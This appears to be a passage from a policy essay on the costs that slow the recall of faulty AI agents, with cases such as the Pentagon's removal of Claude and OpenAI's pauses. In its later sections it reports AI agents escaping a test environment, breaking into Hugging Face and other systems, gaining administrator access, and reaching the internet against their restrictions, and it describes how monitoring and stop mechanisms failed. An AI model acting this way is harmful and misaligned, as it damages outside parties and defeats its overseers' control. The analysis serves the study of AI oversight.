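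Blame seems to depend more on how much the principal specified. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, a different group rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. A principal that sets a goal and leaves the method open may therefore escape some of the blame.

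Delegating to an AI agent may also make misconduct more likely. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated to machines, and over 80 per cent cheated when they could simply give the machine a goal. Principals who profit from such misconduct have little reason to disown the agent until someone finds out.

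Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that a person chose to hack the accounts after an AI had asked for money. Participants rated that person's blame at about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. An officer would presumably make a better scapegoat than a model. When the researchers added a developer that had skipped its safety tests, participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the losses as the AI had. They judged the user less harshly, but their view of the AI hardly changed. This favours customers over developers, since a customer can blame the company that made the model.

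In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people assign fault when they want to blame an AI system but legally cannot. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company running the system and the system itself. About 36 per cent gave the system some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

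Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript had all started by assigning 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved all of the AI's 15 points to the company. Another divided them among the other three parties roughly in proportion to their shares, which raised the company's to 47. The third cut the company's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25 and the user's to 45.

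In 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of that blame. This is largely because the remaining shares must still add up to 100. But in 27 per cent of them, the company ended up with less than its proportional share, as it did with the third juror. Calling its agent "rogue" may therefore help a company in front of a jury, even where the law does not accept this as a defence. However, the mock jurors decided alone and online, and a real jury would hear the victim's lawyer argue the opposite.

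If people do blame principals less for a machine's mistakes, principals might not recall machines any sooner, because they would face less blame both for admitting the mistake and for leaving the machine in place.

### Giving up on a machine and sticking with a choice

People can be quick to abandon a machine after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in which participants could tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Participants also lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

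This would lead principals to recall AI agents early, and sometimes too early. For example, the bank might replace its AI mortgage adviser with staff who give worse advice.

Other studies have found less aversion to algorithms. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) showed that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, participants saw how often their possible delegate got puzzles wrong before deciding whether to delegate. About 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to the human, a difference that was not significant. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err, but that showing them it could learn helped restore their trust. A developer that can show a patch working may therefore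 keep users who would otherwise leave.

Research on escalating commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, suggests that some principals will keep an agent for too long. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) asked business students to play an executive funding research in two parts of a company. Some chose which part to fund first, while others learned that a previous executive had chosen. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two parts. Those who had made the first choice themselves and seen it turn out badly gave the most to the part they had chosen.

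Schoorman (1988) found something similar in supervisors' ratings of clerical staff at a large public organisation, a setting closer to the decision to recall an agent. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring someone and agreed with the decision rated that person more favourably than supervisors who had taken no part. Those who had taken part but opposed the hiring gave lower ratings.

The two lines of research probably describe different people. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had not built the model or recommended it to anyone, so they lost nothing by dropping it, whereas Staw's students had made the choice themselves. In a company that uses an AI agent, the staff who see its mistakes every day may want to drop it long before the manager who bought it does, but the manager usually has more say.

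Easy replacement could help with this if it lets the manager correct the mistake without disowning the choice. Switching to a rival implies that the company picked the wrong supplier, while going back to the same supplier's earlier model does not, so a manager may try several versions from the first supplier before switching. A new manager who had no part in the purchase can switch more comfortably, just as the Liberals could have more comfortably recalled Frere, whom they had not appointed.

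### Which principals can disown an agent cheaply

An organisation that uses another company's model for routine work probably loses the least by disavowing it. Its customers may never have heard of the model, and if they have, the organisation can blame the developer. It is still liable to the people the agent harms, as Air Canada was, but it may be able to recover some of what it pays them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it and the developer can agree by contract how to share such losses.

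A developer has nobody further up to blame, and its best-known model may have devoted users. It can still retire that model easily if it has a successor to announce and no urgent reason to act. An urgent recall is harder, because it usually means going back to an older model and saying why. Recalls may also carry more legal risk after 9 December 2026, when, as Nguyen and colleagues note, the EU begins applying strict liability to newly released AI products, so injured people there will not have to prove that the maker was careless. That should make developers more cautious about admitting defects, but also less willing to leave a defective model running.

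The evidence that owners lose less by disowning an AI agent is only suggestive. GPT-4o is a single case, and OpenAI did not say it was removing the model for misconduct. The experiments measured blame, small payments and forecasts, and none followed a principal deciding whether to withdraw an AI agent already in use. A more direct test would compare how long companies keep faulty models they built with how long they keep equally faulty ones they bought. If having to disown a model is a large part of what deters companies from withdrawing it, they should give up the bought models sooner, even when both kinds are equally easy to replace.

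## How integration and dependence slow a replacement

The Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude, even though it had little trouble disowning it and a substitute seemed to be available. Hegseth attacked Claude's maker on the day he ordered the removal, and Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* had already cited a source who said senior defence officials welcomed the chance of a public fight. OpenAI announced a deal to supply a substitute almost immediately. Much of the delay seems to have come from integration cost (I), since staff and contractors had built a lot of their work around Claude.

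### How a free choice becomes dependence

Oliver Williamson explained in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) how a buyer with many possible suppliers can end up depending on one. At first, several bidders compete on equal terms. Once the work starts, the buyer and the winning supplier invest in things that are worth much less outside their relationship, such as machinery made for one customer's parts or staff trained in one supplier's methods. When the contract comes up for renewal, the losing bidders are at a disadvantage, because the buyer would have to make many of those investments again if it switched. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation".

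Suppose the furniture importer can choose between two purchasing agents that cost the same and work equally well. It picks one and spends 60 on connecting it to the accounts, writing its instructions and training staff. If the importer switched later, it would spend 40 of that again. If it had four years of use ahead, the supplier could raise the price by almost 10 a year before the importer gained by switching. Similarly, if the agent stayed at the original price but started making mistakes that cost almost 10 a year, the importer would still do better to keep it.

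This calculation includes the 40 that the importer would have to spend again but not the 60 already spent, so keeping a mediocre agent can be sensible. The importer may do so without the reluctance to admit waste that Anderson saw in colonial ministers.

A supplier can also depend on its customer if it builds things that only that customer wants. Both sides then have a reason to compromise, because both have something to lose. But Anthropic had much less at stake than the Pentagon did. According to Axios, Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annual revenue was $14 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount in one year, it would have made up less than 1.5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

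Williamson thought only some purchases lead to dependence. A company that buys standard bolts can change suppliers whenever it likes. A customer that only asks a model to summarise documents can switch almost as easily, but one that has spent two years building on a particular model would find it harder.

### What accumulates around an agent

An organisation can move some of what it builds around an agent to a new one, but it has to redo other parts.

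- Prompts and workflows are the instructions an agent follows and the chains of automated tasks it carries out. Staff can copy the text to another model in minutes, but they have to test it again, because two models may respond differently to the same words.
- Tools are the databases, programs and other software the agent can use. Companies that connect them through a common standard can reuse most of the work.
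- Permissions determine what the agent may read, change or spend. An organisation often widens them gradually as it comes to trust the agent, and may not want to give a newcomer the same freedom on its first day.
- Security approvals usually cover a particular model in a particular system. The new model needs its own, however similar it is.
- Staff habits include knowing which requests the agent handles badly and which answers need a second look. Nobody can transfer this knowledge to a new model, because it is about the old one's faults.

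AI is probably making some of this easier to replace. A coding agent can rewrite hundreds of prompts for a new model and run the tests overnight. But it can't grant a security approval, and staff still need time to learn how the new model fails. As the technical work takes less effort, approvals and habits will likely make up a larger share of I.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude became the first large language model on the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024 and was the only one there until early 2026. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology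 officer, feared the software might stop working or refuse a request in the middle of the next operation. By his account, he went to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised that they depended on one supplier "without another alternative".

In this account, dependence helped cause the break and then slowed it down. A department with three approved models would have had less to fear from a question about one of them.

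The dispute was over Anthropic's two limits on use, not over any misbehaviour by Claude. The department wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes a department statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

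On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Before the order, one official told Axios that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Another said that rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work, which would complicate an abrupt switch.

The source who told Scientific American that the models were simple to swap was referring only to installing them. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products being used in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Parts of Maven, the Palantir system that analyses intelligence and helps select targets, ran on prompts and workflows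 built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

The replacement systems also had to be recertified for military networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. If he was right, some systems could never have met the six-month limit.

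A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were also "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Another official said that people were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over the matter, but that some had gone back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

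Delay could be reasonable. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. An office that switched at once would pay for the move and might then have to pay again to switch back. Contractors faced the same choice, and some considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The people making these choices had not decided on the recall. Like a colonial ministry that relied on distant officers to carry out its orders, Hegseth had to rely on staff who liked the tool he was removing.

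The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, which moved the date to 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days, pushing the deadline to 29 September. It was almost identical to the first, but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

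The March memo also let a unit keep Claude past the deadline for critical national security work if "no viable alternative exists" and the unit submitted a plan to limit the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). This exemption seems sensible, but it gave the units that had built the most around Claude the best case for keeping it.

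In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". News that the department had stopped using Claude came in early October, after the last of the three deadlines. On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026).

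### How far to trust the official account

Sources who spoke to the BBC in October 2026 contradicted Michael's statement that Maven had moved months earlier. Maven was one of the systems most closely tied to Claude, so if it moved by early summer, even deep integration delayed the Pentagon by only a few months. If it was among the last to move, integration explains more of the delay.

Both accounts may have some truth, because "moved" can mean that a new model is running on the system, that most users have changed over, or that nobody can reach the old model any more, and these could be months apart. Michael had also led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make leaving look easy. The anonymous insiders may have preferred Claude, as many who spoke to Reuters did.

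Sankar's claim of no operational impact warrants similar caution because Palantir sells software that lets customers choose among models, and he said in the same interview that this ability was driving the company's commercial growth. It is also hard to reconcile with the staff who went back to Excel in the spring, unless he meant only that military operations had not suffered.

Even on the least favorable account, the department finished sooner than Saunders's estimate implied. It may have hurried approvals because the order came from the president, or Saunders may have been thinking of larger changes than most offices needed. A company without wartime or political pressure might have taken longer.

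Replacing an AI system could be easier or harder for other organisations than for the Pentagon. Few businesses need security approval for every model, so most should find it easier to switch. But Kahn told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and that it sat on top of existing software and could not launch a weapon. An agent that places orders and pays suppliers by itself would have more permissions and connections to replace.

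Claude's removal also shows how a slow exit reduces the benefit of recall. The department used Claude in the war with Iran while its own memo called the model's maker an unacceptable risk. If the model had been dangerous, the harm could have continued for months after the decision to remove it. Suppose the bank's mortgage adviser would cause 100 units of harm, spread evenly over a year, and the bank needs seven months to remove it. Recall would prevent at most 42 units within the year. If recall costs 50 units in total, it would not be worthwhile even if the bank were certain of the fault, unless the harm would have continued into later years.

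A principal facing a real fault would probably act differently, though. It could restrict the agent's most dangerous work immediately and deal with the rest more slowly, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off flooded roads.

### Keeping several suppliers

Officials came to see their reliance on Claude as a mistake, whatever they thought of Anthropic. Michael said in September that the Pentagon should not have depended on one model, because any supplier might fall behind the others. In March he had told a podcast cited by Ma that he wanted all the leading companies on the same terms, and said, "I need redundancy." By October, according to Sankar, the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and application developers could choose among them.

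The department did something similar for unclassified work. On 31 August it announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, Claude, and found Grok much faster than either. These users were probably comparing the substitutes with an older version of Claude, since every new model needs approval on their network, and that would favor the substitutes. Other users were less satisfied with the department's tools. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal more than its models, because staff could not build agents there or connect it to their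 email.

Keeping several suppliers means paying part of the integration cost in advance. Suppose the importer spends 4 a year to keep a second purchasing agent connected, tested and in occasional use, and this cuts the cost of a switch from 40 to 10. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of having to switch in any one year is above about 13 per cent. The importer also learns more about how the second agent behaves, which makes q less uncertain.

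Many organisations will decide that 13 per cent is too much to spend, at least until something goes wrong. A second supplier also helps less if nobody uses it, because although the approval stays valid, the prompts go out of date and staff never learn the model's weaknesses. Extra suppliers may also bring the same problem as the first. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then, after a backlash from the public and its own staff, hastily added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted.

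### How readily customers switch models

Economists studying customers' behavior have found a good deal of movement between models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Andrey Fradkin (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one connection. Models gained users quickly after release, and their use settled within weeks. Some new models took most of their demand from competitors, while others mainly attracted new use. Many applications used several models at once.

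*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Mert Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, found frequent turnover among the leading models and the companies that make them. If most customers were as stuck as Williamson's theory suggests they could be, the leaders should change less often.

But the leading model in a market can change often even if no customer ever leaves the old one. Suppose one model has the whole market, use grows tenfold over a year, and all the new work goes to a newer model. The old model's share falls from 100 per cent to 10, although every workflow built on it is still running. In a market growing this fast, shares are better evidence of where new work goes than of how easily existing work can be moved.

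OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they use a service whose main attraction is letting them change models without rewriting their connections, so they have already dealt with part of I. The Pentagon's staff had no such service for classified work at the start of 2026. Following individual workflows and recording how long each one stays on its first model would be more useful.

In the second study, open-weight models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models of comparable ability, and the gap persisted, which fits a market where customers switch less readily. If they could switch without effort or expense and the models were equivalent, customers should have moved until the gap closed. Some may stay because switching is difficult or expensive, but they may also value things that ability scores miss, such as reliability, support or a supplier they trust. These reasons are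 hard to separate with the available data.

American companies have since begun moving to cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

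The Pentagon took about seven months to remove one model from one department, so several years for a large part of American business is plausible. But that estimate is a forecast by people arguing for early restrictions, and their case is stronger if later removal looks slow. Removal would also take longer for companies that depend more on the model. A company that sends ordinary requests to a Chinese model could switch within about a week, but one that has trained the model further on its own data would have to repeat that training.

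A company that has downloaded a model's weights avoids one of the dangers in Williamson's account, because the developer can't raise the price of the copy or cut off access to it. The company may therefore feel safer building on the model, which would make the model harder to remove if a serious fault were found later.

### What people forget how to do

When no other model is good enough, a principal may have to give the work back to people, which is harder if they have lost the skill to do it.

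The best evidence so far comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent of the later ones (145 of 648).

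A fall of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The authors suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's help become less attentive without it. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres were busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, compared with 795 before, and a hurried doctor may miss more.

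Another figure in the study also suggests that lost skill does not fully explain the drop in detection. With the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before they had it. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, the assisted examinations should have done at least as well as the old ones. Busier clinics or healthier patients could have lowered the later detection rates both with and without the AI.

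Using AI may also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, who did the research at Anthropic, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and had finished the task only slightly faster. A short exercise can't show what happens over years, but it suggests that staff who join after an agent arrives may be poorly prepared to take over from it.

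The bank's human staff are therefore a worse substitute for the agent in the third year than in the first. Suppose the probability that its mortgage staff would give harmful advice was 0.1 when the agent took over, and has since risen to 0.25 because they are out of practice. The recall threshold in the decision rule then rises by 0.15, even though the costs of recall are unchanged. The bank could slow this loss of skill by having staff handle some customers without the agent every week, much as pilots practise flying by hand.

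### Reluctance to work without AI

METR has found that many programmers no longer want to work without AI, which has disrupted its research. In an experiment published in 2025, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

When METR ran a newer version of its experiment, some programmers declined to take part because they might have to work without AI. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that between 30 and 50 per cent of participants had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with these tasks, so the experiment would have underestimated its benefits. METR concluded that its estimates of the speedup had become unreliable and were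 probably too low.

This reluctance is evidence of dependence, but it doesn't prove that people have lost any ability. A programmer may be able to write the code by hand but find it tedious. The 2025 experiment also shows that people can overestimate how much they depend on a tool, so a manager who asks staff how much a withdrawal would disrupt their work may get an estimate that is too high. The tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the same overestimate is less likely today.

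An inflated estimate of what would be lost by replacing an agent can delay recall as much as an accurate one. The Pentagon staff who called Claude the best model may have been right, but they had used it for longer than any alternative, and some were comparing months of practice with a few days on something new. A principal could check such claims by taking the agent away from a few teams for a week, which would show what breaks and give those teams some practice working without it.

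### Developers that depend on their own models

Developers have built more of their work around AI agents than almost anyone else. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. The company had also estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

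The amount of code overstates what Anthropic would lose without Claude. Useful work has not grown forty-five-fold along with the code, because an agent can write long programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The filing was also addressed to investors, who like to hear that the company's product works. Still, a company that produces most of its code this way would fall far behind its plans if it lost its agents for a month. Many of the engineers who wrote code by hand in 2024 are still there, but they now have far more code to maintain.

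A developer that relies on its own models internally needn't rely on any particular version. If this month's model has a fault, the developer's engineers can go back to last month's and lose only some speed. They also understand the model better than any customer could and need no outside approval to change it. A developer can withdraw a model from the public while its own staff keep using it, so its internal dependence may not delay a public recall.

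Replacing a model is harder when every recent version has the same fault, or when the developer suspects the model of deceiving the people who check it. Going back a month would not help, and the developer might have to go back a year, to a model its current tools were not designed for. The developer would also have to find out which of its code the suspect model wrote, since some of that code may run the tests that the next model has to pass. It would probably use another AI model to check so much code, but its other models probably learned from similar data and may have the same fault.

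## How competition affects the decision to pull back

A developer that goes back to an older model may lose customers to a rival with a better one, and if it also halts training, it falls further behind. This is the competitive cost (C) in the decision rule, and unlike the other costs, it depends largely on what rivals do.

### Two developers deciding whether to pause

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, two developers, A and B, have the same fault in their latest models. Each can pause for six months to fix it or carry on. A developer that pauses loses 1 from the delay. If only one pauses, it also loses 5 in customers and research time to the other. Each developer loses 3 for every faulty model that stays in use, because an accident with either model would bring new rules and public distrust for the whole industry.

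| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A −1, B −1 | A −9, B +2 |
| A carries on | A +2, B −9 | A −6, B −6 |

Both developers would rather pause together, at −1 each, than carry on together, at −6 each. But A does better by 3 if it carries on, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both carry on and end up worse off than if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

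A developer has reason to pause alone only if its own faulty model would do it more than 6 in harm, the combined loss from the delay and the lost customers. The two developers together gain from pausing whenever the harm to them from each model exceeds 0.5. When the harm falls between those figures, competition keeps faulty models in use even though both developers would be better off if they paused together.

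Easy replacement can make A and B more willing to pause. If A could restore a sound older model that kept most of its customers, it might lose only 1 to B by pausing alone, instead of 5. If B had a similar fallback, both would do better to pause whatever the other did. But this works only while the older model is nearly as good as the rival's. In a fast-moving market, last year's model may keep very few customers.

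### Short pauses and pauses that rivals can see

A two-week pause is about a thirteenth as long as the one in the table. If the delay and the lost customers shrink in proportion, a developer that pauses alone loses about 0.5 instead of 6. That is well below the 3 it would save by fixing the fault, so it should pause even if its rival does not. The actual loss of customers may be smaller still, since few organisations can change models in two weeks. But a developer rarely knows at the start whether two weeks will be enough.

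Pausing also becomes easier to sustain if the developers face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other does. A could promise to pause for as long as B does, and to resume permanently if B ever resumes. B would then gain 3 once by resuming but lose 5 in every later round, so resuming is worthwhile for B only if the chance of each further round is below 37.5 per cent. If A needs an extra round to notice, B can gain 3 twice, and the chance of each further round has to be above about 61 per cent to deter B from resuming.

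Developers can easily see whether a rival has released a model, but they usually can't see whether it has stopped training one. In April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI was then finishing a similar model that it planned to release only to a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). That looks like mutual restraint, though both companies may have been worried about the same abilities. Either way, Anthropic had less to lose by waiting, because OpenAI wasn't about to release a similar model to the public.

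Repetition doesn't help if one developer thinks the race will soon be over. A company that expects a decisive lead within a year has little reason to care how its rivals will treat it afterwards.

### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part.

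OpenAI could have acted earlier. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring alert led staff to one of the hacking tests on 27 June, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity put an internal service out of action. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the agents' messages or what they meant. By 13 July agents had broken into Hugging Face.

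After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the active test runs. On 20 July it connected them to the break-in at Hugging Face, and on 21 July it announced its involvement. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew of that used models from the research model's family and had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. It found one more version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July.

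OpenAI also slowed its work on other models. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, about six weeks after the alert, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

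Competition may have made staff reluctant to interrupt tests in June and early July, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it did. The people who decided to carry on seem to have done so because they misjudged what they were looking at, as a colonial ministry with poor reports might, rather than because they were weighing the company's market share.

### A model without customers and a model with them

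OpenAI quarantined the research model completely, but did not mention withdrawing Sol in either its August accounts or its September post on Astra. It said that the incident had not affected the availability of its products, and it was still comparing Astra with Sol in the September post.

The decision rule predicts this if recall is expensive because of customers. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model. Nobody outside the company had built anything on it, and no rival could win its users. Withdrawing Sol, however, would have disrupted customers' work and sent some customers to Anthropic or Google.

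But there would be good reasons to treat the models differently even if OpenAI had no rivals. Sol's agents got into Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data, but the research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits contributed to what happened.

Customers also used Sol with safeguards that OpenAI had left out of the tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to attack the systems around it by a factor of more than 100. If Sol's chance of causing harm worth 100 were 0.5 without safeguards, it might be 0.005 with them. Recalling Sol would then prevent at most 0.5 in expected harm, so on those figures a monopolist would have kept it too.

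OpenAI ran that experiment itself, using the ChatGPT set-up. Companies that build agents on OpenAI's models write their own instructions, so they may not see the same reduction. In another test, OpenAI gave Sol extremely hard hacking tasks without the production safeguards. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI published this unflattering figure for Sol on 1 September, when it was announcing a better-behaved successor.

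OpenAI did recall Sol from the job in which it had misbehaved, much as Waymo kept its cars off certain roads, but left it in its other jobs. The company blocked the hacking test from running and temporarily paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet.

Astra is harder to explain by role or safeguards. It took no part in the incident, but on 19 July agents using a different model from the same family had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI pointed out that this model had different later training, which does a lot to shape behaviour. It then finished Astra with extra alignment training and monitoring, and published the safety report for its release on 3 September. Six days later it added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model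 is reliable in every setting.

OpenAI therefore gave up a research prototype and spent weeks making Astra, a commercial model, safe enough to sell. A company without competitors might have done the same, because Astra was worth more than the prototype and further training seemed to work. It might have spent longer making Astra safe, though.

### What it cost to pause alone

On the figures in the payoff table, OpenAI should not have paused. Anthropic, its closest rival, said on 14 August that it had no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes. (A government order had already taken Anthropic's best models offline for nearly three weeks that summer, so it may have been less willing to lose more time.)

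One explanation is that the pause was short and partial. Smaller training runs and product work continued. Another is that the incident had already made carrying on riskier. It was publicly known that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. A second break-in a month later would have done far more damage than the first, most of it to OpenAI rather than its rivals.

Pausing also had benefits that the table leaves out. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including the head of safety systems. Researchers who can move to a competitor within weeks have some of the influence over their employer that Cecil Rhodes's well-connected recruits had over the British government. Unlike those recruits, OpenAI's researchers were pressing their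 principal to hold back.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). They had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing and assure governments that their models were safe. A brief pause may have helped reassure governments without slowing growth much. Restraint can even attract customers. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. But free downloads are a weak guide to revenue, and the people who admired Anthropic's refusal did not have to give up a product because of it.

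OpenAI said the pause came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", and experts told Fortune that the computing needed just to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. While OpenAI was preparing to release Astra with its strongest hacking abilities restricted, Anthropic released updated models that addressed customers' complaints about price and about how readily one model refused requests. How many customers OpenAI lost, if any, is not public.

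Some of the cost is ongoing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. A rival that skips such monitoring can train and test its models more cheaply. A company can make up for two lost weeks, but an ongoing expense gives it a stronger reason to loosen the rules later.

In September OpenAI stopped again, after a research model that should have had no internet access found a way to consult an outside chatbot on the 20th. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on its most advanced models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Monitoring had caught the behaviour in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had announced in August, staff should have paused the run if they could not rule out a false alarm within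 half an hour of a serious alert. OpenAI acknowledged that its mechanism for stopping runs automatically had failed. Competition is unlikely to explain a two-hour delay.

The second stop suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to pause. The September model had gained only limited access, whereas a more serious warning in June had not stopped a single test. By autumn OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so it had good reason to worry.

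Neither pause gave rivals much chance to join in. OpenAI announced the two-week pause as something it had already done. It described the second pause publicly on 23 October, more than three weeks after resuming training on 1 October, so even a competitor willing to stop whenever OpenAI did would have learned of it too late.

### What developers have promised about halting

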